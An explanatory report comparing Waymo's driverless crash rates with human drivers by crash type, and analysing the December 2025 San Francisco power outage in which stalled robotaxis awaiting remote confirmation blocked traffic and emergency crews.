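The result for front-to-rear crashes is less secure than the result for intersection crashes. One way to test both is to replace Waymo's benchmark with the unadjusted IIHS rates in every city except Atlanta, which IIHS did not study, and to remove the allowance for unreported crashes from Atlanta's figure. This test is unfair to Waymo because it compares nearly complete AV reports with incomplete human ones. If the mix of crash types stayed the same, human drivers would have about 160 intersection crashes and 68 front-to-rear crashes. Waymo's 88 front-to-rear crashes would exceed the human figure, but its 15 intersection crashes would still be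 less than a tenth of it.

### Crossing and turning crashes

Teoh and colleagues combined T-bone and angle crashes because police record them in similar ways. Waymo's driverless cars had 23 of these crashes, or 61% fewer per mile than human drivers (95% confidence interval 41% to 74%). The study has no separate category for turning crashes. The combined group also isn't limited to intersections, since a car pulling out of a driveway can hit the side of another.

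The 61% is well below the 96% that Waymo reports for intersections. Waymo counts only crashes with injuries, which AVs seem to reduce more than minor crashes, and it uses a higher benchmark. Its cars also drove more than four-fifths of the 271 million miles after the IIHS data ended, so the software may have improved by then.

Across all companies, the AV was the striking vehicle in 10 of the 45 T-bone and angle crashes that Teoh and colleagues considered worth reporting to the police. They judged it the main contributor, or possibly the main contributor, in six. The second figure is more informative because an AV can cause a crash without striking anyone, for example by pulling out too late. But that figure depends on descriptions the companies wrote.

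*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) instead compares the mix of crash types, a method that needs no mileage data and can therefore include every company. Jang used a language model to sort the companies' descriptions into the categories of a national sample of police-reported crashes, then compared 828 AV incidents from 2021 to 2024 with that sample.

Turn-across-path crashes, which mainly involve left turns in front of oncoming traffic, made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. The share was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large, depending on how Jang excluded minor incidents and weighted the human sample. Under a stricter definition of "driverless" that left almost only Waymo's cars, it was 0.09 to 0.32 times as large.

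A smaller share of turning crashes does not necessarily mean fewer of them per mile. If AVs crashed three times as often as humans overall, they would have more turning crashes per mile even if these made up 4% of AV crashes and 10% of human crashes. But Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers. Combining the 68% reduction from IIHS with Jang's stricter range suggests that Waymo's cars have 90–97% fewer turn-across-path crashes per mile, though this estimate is rough because the two studies compare AVs with different groups of human drivers.

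The language model may have misclassified some crashes. Its crash type matched the one implied by other fields in the federal data in 74% of the cases that Jang could check, but those fields can't identify turn-across-path crashes. The model would have to miss more than half of the turn-across-path crashes for its errors to account for the result.

Jang also made a cruder count, without the model, of every crash in which either vehicle was turning left or making a U-turn. The AVs' share was still lower in the unweighted comparisons, but it was higher when Jang weighted the human crashes to resemble the places where AVs drive. The finding is therefore fairly strong but not certain.

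AVs were also much more likely than human-driven vehicles to be stationary when a crash happened at an intersection. In crashes between vehicles going straight on crossing roads, the AV was stationary in 20% of cases, compared with 0.4% for human-driven vehicles. In crashes where one vehicle turned into another's path, the figures were 42% and 5%.

Jang's categories do not show whether a stationary AV was behind the line or in the middle of the intersection when it was hit, so they cannot be used to tell which of two explanations is more common. The AV may have stopped on seeing a driver run a stop sign and been hit anyway, which would fit the optimists' account. Or it may have started to cross, hesitated and stopped in the other driver's path.

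### A study that found higher odds when turning

Jang discusses a study by Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024) that seems to contradict the finding on turns. They compared 2,100 crashes involving automated vehicles with 35,113 involving human-driven vehicles in California, matching the two groups on the conditions of the crash. Crashes were less likely with automation in most situations, but the odds of a crash with automation were 1.98 times as high as with a human driver when turning and 5.25 times as high at dawn or dusk.

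Their automated group included cars with driver-assistance systems, while Jang's comparison covers driverless cars. Data for that group also came partly from California's own reports, which companies had to file for property damage of any amount. Jang excluded incidents that people would be unlikely to report to the police.

The two studies also define turning differently. If an AV stops for a pedestrian halfway through a right turn and another vehicle hits it from behind, the AV is turning when it crashes, but Jang's scheme would record a rear-end crash. AVs could therefore have more crashes while turning but few in which they turn across another vehicle's path. This explanation is plausible but untested, because Jang does not try to reconcile the results case by case.

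Neither study has data on how often the cars turned. A robotaxi on short city trips probably makes more turns per mile than an ordinary car, which would raise its number of turning crashes even if each turn were safer. Waymo's low rate of intersection crashes per mile is better evidence about driverless cars than odds from a sample that includes cars with driver assistance.

### Whether cautious AVs are rear-ended more often

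The belief that AVs attract rear-end crashes goes back to the early California tests. Jang reports that Favarò and colleagues (2017) analysed crashes from September 2014 to March 2017 and found that in most of them, another vehicle hit the AV from behind, usually when the AV was stopped or nearly so.

Crashes in later tests followed a similar pattern. Chen and Shladover examined 145 crashes involving AVs with a safety driver in San Francisco between December 2019 and November 2022. The AV was stationary in half of them. Of the 84 reports that gave a collision type for the AV, half were for rear-end crashes.

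The test cars rarely ran into other road users. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covers 6.1 million miles with trained operators and records one crash in which the AV struck the vehicle ahead. That crash was simulated, and it began when another driver cut in front of the AV and immediately braked.

None of this shows that AVs are rear-ended unusually often, because a high share can simply reflect fewer crashes of other kinds, as in the earlier example of two fleets. Waymo's current figures for injury crashes show how large this effect can be:

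| Injury crashes over 271.3 million miles | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| All other types | 855 | 95 | −89% |
| Total | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Front-to-rear as a share of the total | 17% | 48% | |

Front-to-rear crashes went from 0.62 per million miles to 0.32, but their share nearly tripled because other crashes fell much further.

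However, the halved rate doesn't show that other drivers hit Waymo's cars less often. Every two-vehicle front-to-rear crash has one striking and one struck vehicle, so human drivers as a group are in each role equally often. A fleet that never rear-ended anyone, but was rear-ended as often as human drivers, would have 50% fewer front-to-rear crashes, which is close to Waymo's 48% reduction.

Rear-end crashes in which a driverless car strikes the vehicle ahead have to be counted separately from those in which it is struck, as Teoh and colleagues did for two-vehicle crashes. In about 50 million miles, Waymo's driverless cars struck the vehicle ahead twice, 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles rear-ended them 13 times, 40% less often than human drivers were rear-ended. The confidence interval for the second figure runs from 65% less often to 3% more often, which narrowly includes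 no difference.

This is the best direct test of whether AVs get hit from behind more often, and it suggests they get hit less often. It makes a large increase very unlikely for Waymo's cars in the areas studied, at least for crashes serious enough to report to the police. It does not test whether strict rule-following caused some of the 13 crashes.

### Why the effect of braking is still unknown

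An AV's driving style can prevent some rear-end crashes and cause others. If braking earlier and more smoothly prevented 60 of every 100 such crashes, but unexpected stops added 20, there would be 60 crashes instead of 100. That matches the 40% reduction that IIHS found, yet unexpected stops would have caused a third of the remaining crashes. A company could then reduce crashes further by avoiding needless stops, even though its cars already do better than human drivers.

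The crash totals reflect other differences as well as the effect of braking. Robotaxis stop often to pick up passengers, and each stop adds a risk of being hit. Waymo's cars are also newer than most human-driven vehicles and easy to recognise, so other drivers may follow them more carefully or, as the lane-change recordings suggest, cut in more closely.

Jang estimated the AVs' tendency to strike others by comparing how often they were the striking and the struck vehicle in the more serious rear-end crashes. The AVs struck another vehicle 0.12 times for every time they were struck, compared with 1 for human drivers. This method assumes that the chance of being struck depends only on how much a car drives. If AVs get hit more often because they brake abruptly, the ratio overstates how well they avoid hitting the car in front.

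Jang found no sign of this problem, because AVs were stationary in 52% of their rear-end crashes, compared with 65% for human-driven vehicles. But a car that brakes sharply may still be moving when the driver behind hits it, so the lower figure doesn't rule out abrupt braking and might even result from it.

None of these studies compares otherwise identical AVs with different braking settings on the same streets, which would be a better test. Researchers could also use the cars' recordings to check whether a sudden stop came before each crash and whether it was necessary, but these studies don't.

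Waymo's comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, even if the company had to report them to NHTSA. Police data for human drivers leave out untouched vehicles too, so the comparison is consistent, but it misses crashes in which an impatient driver stuck behind a Waymo car collides with another car.

### Cruise, Zoox, Tesla and Baidu

The favourable crash rates come from one company, Waymo. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless cars in San Francisco until October 2023. In the period that Chen and Shladover studied, Cruise's driverless cars had 44 crashes in about 727,000 miles, or 61 per million, while Waymo's had 14 in just under a million miles.

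These figures include very minor contacts, and the two companies may not have driven at the same times or on the same streets. Even so, a fourfold difference is too large to attribute to chance. It suggests that low crash rates depend on how well a particular system works, and that removing the driver is not enough to achieve them.

The choice of benchmark matters even more for Cruise than for Waymo. Uber's drivers had 15.5 reported crashes per million miles in San Francisco, about a quarter of Cruise's rate. Cruise claimed 65% fewer collisions over its first million miles by comparing itself with a University of Michigan estimate of 65 crashes per million miles for human ride-hailing drivers. Chen and Shladover object that the Michigan estimate may count some crashes twice, but they acknowledge that Uber's figure is probably too low.

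Cruise's crashes also differed in kind from Waymo's. Among driverless crashes that people would probably have reported to the police, 12 of Cruise's 41 (29%) were T-bones, compared with 11 of Waymo's 64 (17%), according to Teoh and colleagues. Only 17% of Cruise's were front-to-rear, compared with 30% of Waymo's. The pessimists' claim that AVs mostly get hit from behind therefore fits Waymo, the safer company, better than Cruise. This is to be expected, because when a company avoids more of the other kinds of crash, rear-end crashes make up a larger share of those that remain.

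Zoox had 53 incidents in the IIHS sample, 10 of them serious enough to report to the police. It does not publish the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. None of these studies gives a crash rate for Tesla's or Baidu's robotaxis. Baidu operates mainly in China, so it falls largely outside American crash reporting.

The finding on rear-end crashes may extend beyond Waymo. When Jang excluded Waymo's cars, the remaining AVs still hit another vehicle from behind only 0.14 times for each time they were hit from behind. Because there were so few cases, the confidence interval ran from 0 to 0.45.

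### Objections to the data

Critics object that AV companies supply both the crash reports and the mileage. The objection has some merit, because NHTSA penalised Cruise for failing to fully report a 2023 crash in which one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Nearly all the crash descriptions that Teoh and colleagues read were partly blacked out, and a few completely.

A company's wording can also influence how researchers classify its crashes. In 26 cases, the recorded points of contact showed that the AV had struck the other vehicle, but Jang's language model classified only seven of them that way from the company's description. Jang therefore used the points of contact for the main estimate of who struck whom.

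Waymo replies that the law requires reporting, that NHTSA can investigate gaps, and that anyone can download its data and repeat the calculations. Insurance claims provide a partly separate check, because people who file claims against Waymo have no reason to hide its crashes. Waymo cites a study of 25 million miles, led by the insurer Swiss Re, that found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. However, Waymo collaborated on the study and supplied the mileage.

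Empty cars also make AVs look safer when researchers count injuries. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the police-reportable crashes had nobody inside, whereas a human-driven car always has at least one person who could be hurt. Jang estimates that this explains about 42% of the difference between AV and human crashes in how often somebody was injured. Empty cars can't explain the reduction in airbag crashes, because Waymo's airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car. They also don't explain the 68% reduction that IIHS found, which includes crashes without injuries.

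These comparisons also cover a limited range of roads and weather. They exclude freeways for both AVs and human drivers, and none of Waymo's five areas gets much snow. Almost half of Waymo's police-reportable crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or lower, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Waymo's location weighting should correct for part of this difference, but the results may not carry over to a stop sign on a fast rural road, where a driver who misjudges a gap is more likely to be killed.

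A car that is safer than the average human driver benefits other road users, but that alone does not meet the stricter "careful and competent" standard in British law. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, says the cars are safer "on a limited scale" but considers the reporting system too weak to monitor a large expansion. Teoh and colleagues recommend that every company report its mileage by month and location.

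### Traffic lights and stop signs

None of these sources separates intersections with traffic lights from those without. Waymo's public table groups all intersections together, and IIHS classifies crashes by the kind of impact. Jang's scheme records whether an intersection is a crossroads, a T-junction or a roundabout, but not how it is controlled.

Waymo's crash count is still low enough to limit how high its crash rate at unsignalised intersections could have been. If half of the 404 expected crashes would have happened there, roughly in line with NHTSA's national figures for fatal crashes, the expected number would be 202. Waymo had 15 crashes, so even if all of them happened at those intersections, the reduction would be 93%. If only a tenth of the expected crashes would have happened there, the reduction would still be at least 63%. Waymo's cars could have matched or exceeded the human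 rate only if unsignalised intersections accounted for less than 4% of the expected crashes.

This reasoning assumes that Waymo's cars use unsignalised intersections about as often as human drivers do. If Waymo's route planning avoids difficult left turns from side streets, some of the reduction comes from choosing easier routes rather than handling the turns better. Passengers would be safer either way, but in a city full of AVs, the cars could not all avoid these turns without adding traffic elsewhere.

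No similar limit is possible for front-to-rear crashes, because the table doesn't show how many of the 88 injury crashes happened at stop signs, at traffic lights or between intersections. Waymo publishes crash locations, so researchers could match them to maps of stop signs, much as Rahmani and colleagues did with driving recordings. They would also need to know how often AVs and human drivers stop at those signs to tell whether a full stop makes a rear-end crash more likely.

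## What happened when San Francisco's traffic lights failed

Crash records contain little information about congestion, and the results of traffic simulations depend on their designers' assumptions. A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 provided evidence from real streets. A fire at a substation owned by the utility PG&E cut power to roughly 30% of the city, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. About 130,000 residents lost power, according to Reuters' *Waymo vows to improve emergency response protocols after San Francisco power outage* (2025). Hundreds of Waymo's driverless cars were on streets where the traffic lights had failed. They crossed intersections successfully thousands of times, but some stood still for many minutes, blocking buses, fire crews and an ambulance.

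The outage was probably the largest test so far of AVs at intersections whose signals had failed. It was unplanned, though, and the fullest accounts come from Waymo and the city, which disagree about what regulators should do next. Both filed their accounts with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses robotaxi companies to carry passengers.

### From the first unlit signals to the suspension of service

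Waymo (2026) told the CPUC that its cars treat an unlit traffic light as a four-way stop. Sometimes the car also sends a request to remote staff to confirm that it is safe and appropriate to go, and waits for their answer. *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a Waymo blog post published three days after the outage, explains that the company introduced this check as a precaution during its early deployment. The check had worked during smaller outages.

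The timeline below combines Waymo's account with *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency (SFMTA) filed for itself and the city's police, fire and emergency departments. The time of the mayor's message comes from Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | Some traffic lights have already failed |
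| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation and find a Waymo car blocking traffic |
| About 3:00 pm | Waymo begins returning cars to the depot because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5:00 pm | Requests for confirmation rise well above the usual number |
| 5:14 pm | Dispatchers send out an ambulance, which meets a disabled Waymo car on the way |
| 5:32 pm | Dispatchers send firefighters to a fire near Grant Avenue, where a Waymo car blocks one unit |
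| 5:46 pm | Mayor Daniel Lurie texts Waymo's chief executive about the car on Grant Avenue |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 6:00–8:00 pm | The city receives its largest number of reports about AVs |

Waymo says its cars had no notable trouble with unlit signals in the first few hours. The car at the substation and the city's calls to Waymo's hotline, which began at about 3 pm, suggest that there were some problems that afternoon. Waymo does not explain why requests jumped at about 5 pm. More lights may have failed by then, or traffic may have got heavier. The sun also set at about that time, which may have made the intersections harder for the software to assess.

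When requests arrive even slightly faster than staff can answer them, long waits soon follow. For example, if staff can answer ten requests a minute and twelve arrive, 60 cars will be waiting after half an hour, and the next car to request help will wait six minutes. These numbers are illustrative, because Waymo has not disclosed how many remote staff were on duty.

Suspending the service did not clear the streets at once, because cars already stuck still needed help and those heading for a depot might have to cross more intersections without working lights. Some of the evening reports may also have been about cars stuck since before 5:55 pm.

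### What Waymo and the city counted

At a CPUC conference on 9 January 2026, Waymo refused to say how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*. Three weeks later, it voluntarily released some figures. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars had driven in the affected area, with a total of 1,593 stoppages. The CPUC defines a stoppage as a stop of at least 120 seconds in which the car "cannot proceed" without outside help.

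Waymo reported that more than 96% of the stoppages ended with the car driving on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in the remaining cases, of which SFCTA reported at least 63. Some of those cars were parked out of the way of traffic. There were more than 1,500 stoppages, which SFCTA mistakenly gave as the number of robotaxis that stalled. Cars in the area averaged almost two stoppages each.

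Waymo prefers to cite the more than 7,000 unlit signals that its cars crossed that day. Even if every stoppage had happened at an unlit signal, no more than about 23% of these crossings would have involved one, so most involved no stop as long as two minutes. But a car that waited 110 seconds before crossing would still count as a success, even if it delayed the drivers behind it.

The 1,593 stoppages add up to at least 53 hours, counting two minutes for each. The true total must be higher, because some cars blocked the road for far longer. Waymo has not published the durations.

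The *Highway Capacity Manual* gives a rate of one car every 9.6 seconds from each single-lane approach to a busy all-way stop. At that rate, if a car waits at the line for two minutes, the queue behind it misses about 12 turns to go. The intersection as a whole would lose less, because drivers on the other approaches could go a little sooner. With a second lane, some drivers could go round the stopped car. But a car stuck in the middle of the intersection could hold up traffic from every direction.

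Waymo objects that the total does not measure its effect on traffic, because many things besides unlit signals can stop a car for two minutes, such as other people's erratic driving, congested merges or a stationary vehicle ahead. It adds that only an expert review of each stop can establish with certainty whether the car needed remote assistance. The objection is reasonable, since a car stuck in a jam with everyone else isn't necessarily causing it. But Waymo is best placed to carry out that review, and its filing does not break the total down by cause.

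SFMTA replied that the city could not check the objection, because Waymo treats the location and duration of its stoppages as confidential. It asked the CPUC to make this information public and proposed that Waymo and city staff review it together. The city conceded that the effects of stranded AVs are difficult to separate from those of the outage, and argued that preparing for the next emergency matters more than separating the two exactly.

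The city's records list 42 incidents involving AVs between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A quarter of the reports mentioned more than one AV. In seven incidents, stationary Waymo cars blocked vehicles run by Muni, the city's public transport service, delaying one by 41 minutes.

The city believes that 42 is a serious undercount, because its staff were too busy to write everything down. A single ordinary Saturday is also a weak baseline, and residents may be more likely to report an empty car stopped in the road than a stalled car with a driver. The sevenfold increase is good evidence that something went wrong, but it cannot be used to calculate the delay.

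### Blocked emergency crews

The fire department recorded three incidents in which Waymo cars interfered with its work. At the substation, firefighters had to move a car to make room for other units. A disabled Waymo car stopped the ambulance on its way to a call near Natoma Street and 7th Street. Staff called Waymo's hotline at 5:28 pm, and again at 5:55 pm to ask when a field team would come. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. SFMTA does not say whether the delay harmed the patient.

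The third car blocked Grant Avenue while firefighters responded to a nearby fire. At 5:32 pm, as soon as the call came in, dispatchers had sent AV companies a message to avoid the area, but 21 minutes later a dispatcher was still on hold with Waymo.

Between about 3 pm and 8 pm, dispatchers called the hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The hotline's failure can't be blamed on the power cut alone, because dispatchers had also called it five times without an effective response on 8 June 2025, when the city had activated its emergency operations centre. Waymo acted that day only after the mayor sent a text.

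AVs accounted for only a small part of the strain on emergency services. Operators answered 3,978 emergency calls that day, compared with an average of 2,785, and most were unrelated to AVs. The fire department's calls rose by 58%. But the three blocked responses are the strongest evidence of harm in either filing, because dispatch records link a particular car to a particular place and time.

Neither filing mentions a collision involving a Waymo car during the outage. This is consistent with the company's low crash rate, but one day of mostly slow traffic adds little to a record covering 271 million miles. Collision figures would not include any harm to a patient whose ambulance came late.

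### Which causes the evidence can separate

The four-way-stop rule is unlikely to be the main reason Waymo's cars stalled. The cars had been following it since the first lights failed, but the company saw no sharp rise in requests until about 5 pm. Human drivers also have to take turns when the lights fail, so the rule would have caused long queues even if people had been driving every car.

The evidence is much stronger for the confirmation step, because Waymo acknowledges that delayed answers kept some cars stationary and added to congestion. Philip Koopman, an AV safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, called the episode an "operational management failure", according to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. Traffic law did not require the cars to consult anyone before going. Waymo had added the confirmation step as a precaution,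 so these delays are evidence against excessive caution rather than against obeying the law.

*On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, written by the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith shortly after the outage, considered other explanations. The power cut might have disabled the wireless network, leaving cars unable to reach anyone, or the cars might have rejected advice from staff. Waymo's later account makes a complete loss of communication unlikely, because staff were still answering requests, though more slowly. It doesn't rule out weak connections in some places or rejected advice in some cases.

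Smith also noticed that some robotaxis in the pictures were blocking others, which could make a backlog much worse. If ten AVs are stuck in one lane and staff answer requests in the order they arrive, an answer to the fifth car is useless until the four ahead of it have moved, and by then the fifth car may need to send another request. Smith suggests that staff may need to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately. The city's reports of incidents with several AVs fit this explanation, but neither side has counted how many cars were stuck behind another AV.

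The AVs' effect is hardest to separate from that of ordinary gridlock. Waymo blamed the citywide gridlock mainly on the size of the outage and the number of failed lights, which is plausible, since human drivers were also stuck. Measuring the AVs' contribution would require comparing similar streets without working lights, some with stalled AVs and some without.

| Possible cause | Evidence | What remains unknown |
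|---|---|---|
| Four-way-stop rule | Cars used it for hours before the surge in requests | How much delay it caused for all drivers |
| Confirmation step | Waymo acknowledges the backlog and its effect on traffic | How many of the 1,593 stoppages it caused |
| AVs blocking one another | Pictures, and a quarter of the city's 42 reports mention several AVs | How many cars were stuck this way, and for how long |
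| General gridlock | Both sides describe widespread disruption | How bad traffic would have been without AVs |

Researchers could answer most of these questions with a log of every stoppage that recorded the time and place, whether the light was working, when the car sent a request for help, when staff replied and what was in front of the car. The public figures are totals that can't be broken down by cause.

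The confirmation step also raises a question about what counts as an AV. Under the industry's standard levels of automation, a Level 4 system must be able to bring the car to a safe state without human help, while a Level 3 system may rely on a person to take over. Smith argues that a car arguably belongs in Level 3 if it pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not. Waymo's cars had nobody inside to take over, so by that standard the remote staff were more essential to the system than the word "driverless" suggests.

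### Software changes and the regulators' response

Within three days, Waymo announced that it would send its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross intersections with failed lights more decisively. By the end of January, it could mark an area as blacked out, which reduces requests, and had set up an alert for spikes in them.

On 2 March 2026, a committee of the city's Board of Supervisors questioned Waymo about the outage. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) quotes Chinmay Jain, a director of product management at Waymo, as saying that during a regional outage the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at unlit lights. Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response programme, accepted full responsibility for the communication gaps on the evening of the outage. Waymo and city officials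 agreed that the company relied too much on first responders to move its cars.

The company would not tell supervisors how long its disabled cars had blocked traffic, how many remote staff it has for each car, or when it would have enough capacity to respond faster. These details matter because the software change addresses only one source of requests for remote help. An earthquake could knock out traffic lights, block roads and damage the mobile network at the same time, and cars that can cross unlit intersections on their own might still need help with the other problems.

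The change also removes a safety check, because remote workers can no longer catch a car's misjudgment of an unlit intersection before it sets off. This may be a good trade, since cars waiting for approval blocked streets in an already crowded city, but Waymo's announcements included no crash or delay figures for the new procedure.

The city's transport agency, SFMTA, asked the CPUC and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to require emergency plans that match the size of each fleet and include practice exercises with local agencies. Waymo argued that the outage raised no safety or reliability issue for the CPUC's rulemaking to address.

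The DMV announced in December 2025 that it was writing rules to hold remote drivers and assistants to high standards, according to *California in talks with autonomous vehicle operators over emergency response plans* (2025). A stricter state bill, SB 1246, would require an obstructing AV to be moved within five minutes of detecting the problem if the car can still drive, or within 30 minutes if it needs a tow truck or field crew, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. Even if Waymo had been subject to such a rule and complied with it, the ambulance might still have waited half an hour.

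Despite the outage, the CPUC approved Waymo's expansion to the rest of the Bay Area, Sacramento and much of Southern California on 14 August 2026, as Maxwell (2026) reported in *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area*. According to the approval letter (CPUC, 2026), commission staff had first asked for more information about rider safety during operational disruptions, a narrower subject than the city's concerns about blocked roads and emergency crews.

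### When an officer directs the traffic

During the December outage, police directed traffic at some intersections. An officer's instructions override the signs, the lights and the usual order of turns, so a car that treats every dark traffic light as a four-way stop would break the law if it went while an officer was holding back its lane.

Waymo filed a recall over this kind of intersection in November 2026. *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the recall followed a collision in which a Waymo car had been following an officer's directions when something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes the problem as cars failing to stay stopped for police hand signals. The recall appears to cover the entire fleet of 4,488 cars.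 Waymo finished installing the software update on 6 November, about two weeks before it filed the recall.

Knowing how long an officer's signal applies is harder than recognising a raised hand. Suppose an officer signals a car to stop and a bus then passes between them. If the car ignores the signal once the officer is out of sight, it may drive into traffic that the officer has just waved through. If it obeys until it receives a new signal, it could wait indefinitely after the officer has walked away. A person would usually remember the signal, look for the officer and watch what other drivers were doing.

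Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, argues that the difficulty arises because driving involves social behaviour as well as rules. When the lights fail, people nod and wave to settle whose turn it is. A car also has to decide whether a person waving it through a red light has the authority to do so. This supports the view that AVs must understand other people, but they also have to recognise when someone is in charge, such as a police officer, and obey rather than negotiate.

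The changes for unlit traffic lights and hand signals still need to be checked on the road, because a completed update may not solve the problem. In the same month, NHTSA opened an inquiry into Waymo cars that had passed stopped school buses, and most of the violations happened after the company said it had installed a fix, according to Claims Journal.

### Measuring delay on an ordinary day

The outage provides little evidence about how AVs affect traffic when the lights work and the remote staff are not overloaded. Neither Waymo's filing nor the city's contains a before-and-after measurement of delay at ordinary intersections. The comparison of 42 incidents with six comes closest, but it counts reports and includes only one normal day.

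Earlier complaints about AVs can help a city find a recurring problem, but they also don't include how many AVs passed without trouble or how many seconds other drivers lost. In the months before August 2023, city transport and fire officials documented dozens of cases in which AVs stopped unexpectedly and held up traffic, according to Mexico Business News. In 2024, people in Wuhan, China, complained about slow cars from Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service.

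The driving recordings that Li and colleagues analysed are more useful because they show that encounters at intersections took longer to clear when an AV was involved, but they do not measure the effect on the queue behind.

A simple before-and-after study could easily miss that effect. If AVs make up 2% of the cars at a busy all-way stop and each takes an extra second to set off, the average interval between departures rises by only 0.02 seconds. Day-to-day changes in weather or traffic would hide an increase that small.

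Researchers could instead film one intersection and time how long each car at the front of the queue takes to go once its turn comes. If these start-up times typically vary by about two seconds around their average, the study would need about 250 departures by AVs and 250 by human drivers to have an 80% chance of detecting a half-second difference at the usual 5% significance level. The same video would show how many cars were waiting behind and whether another driver had taken the AV's turn.
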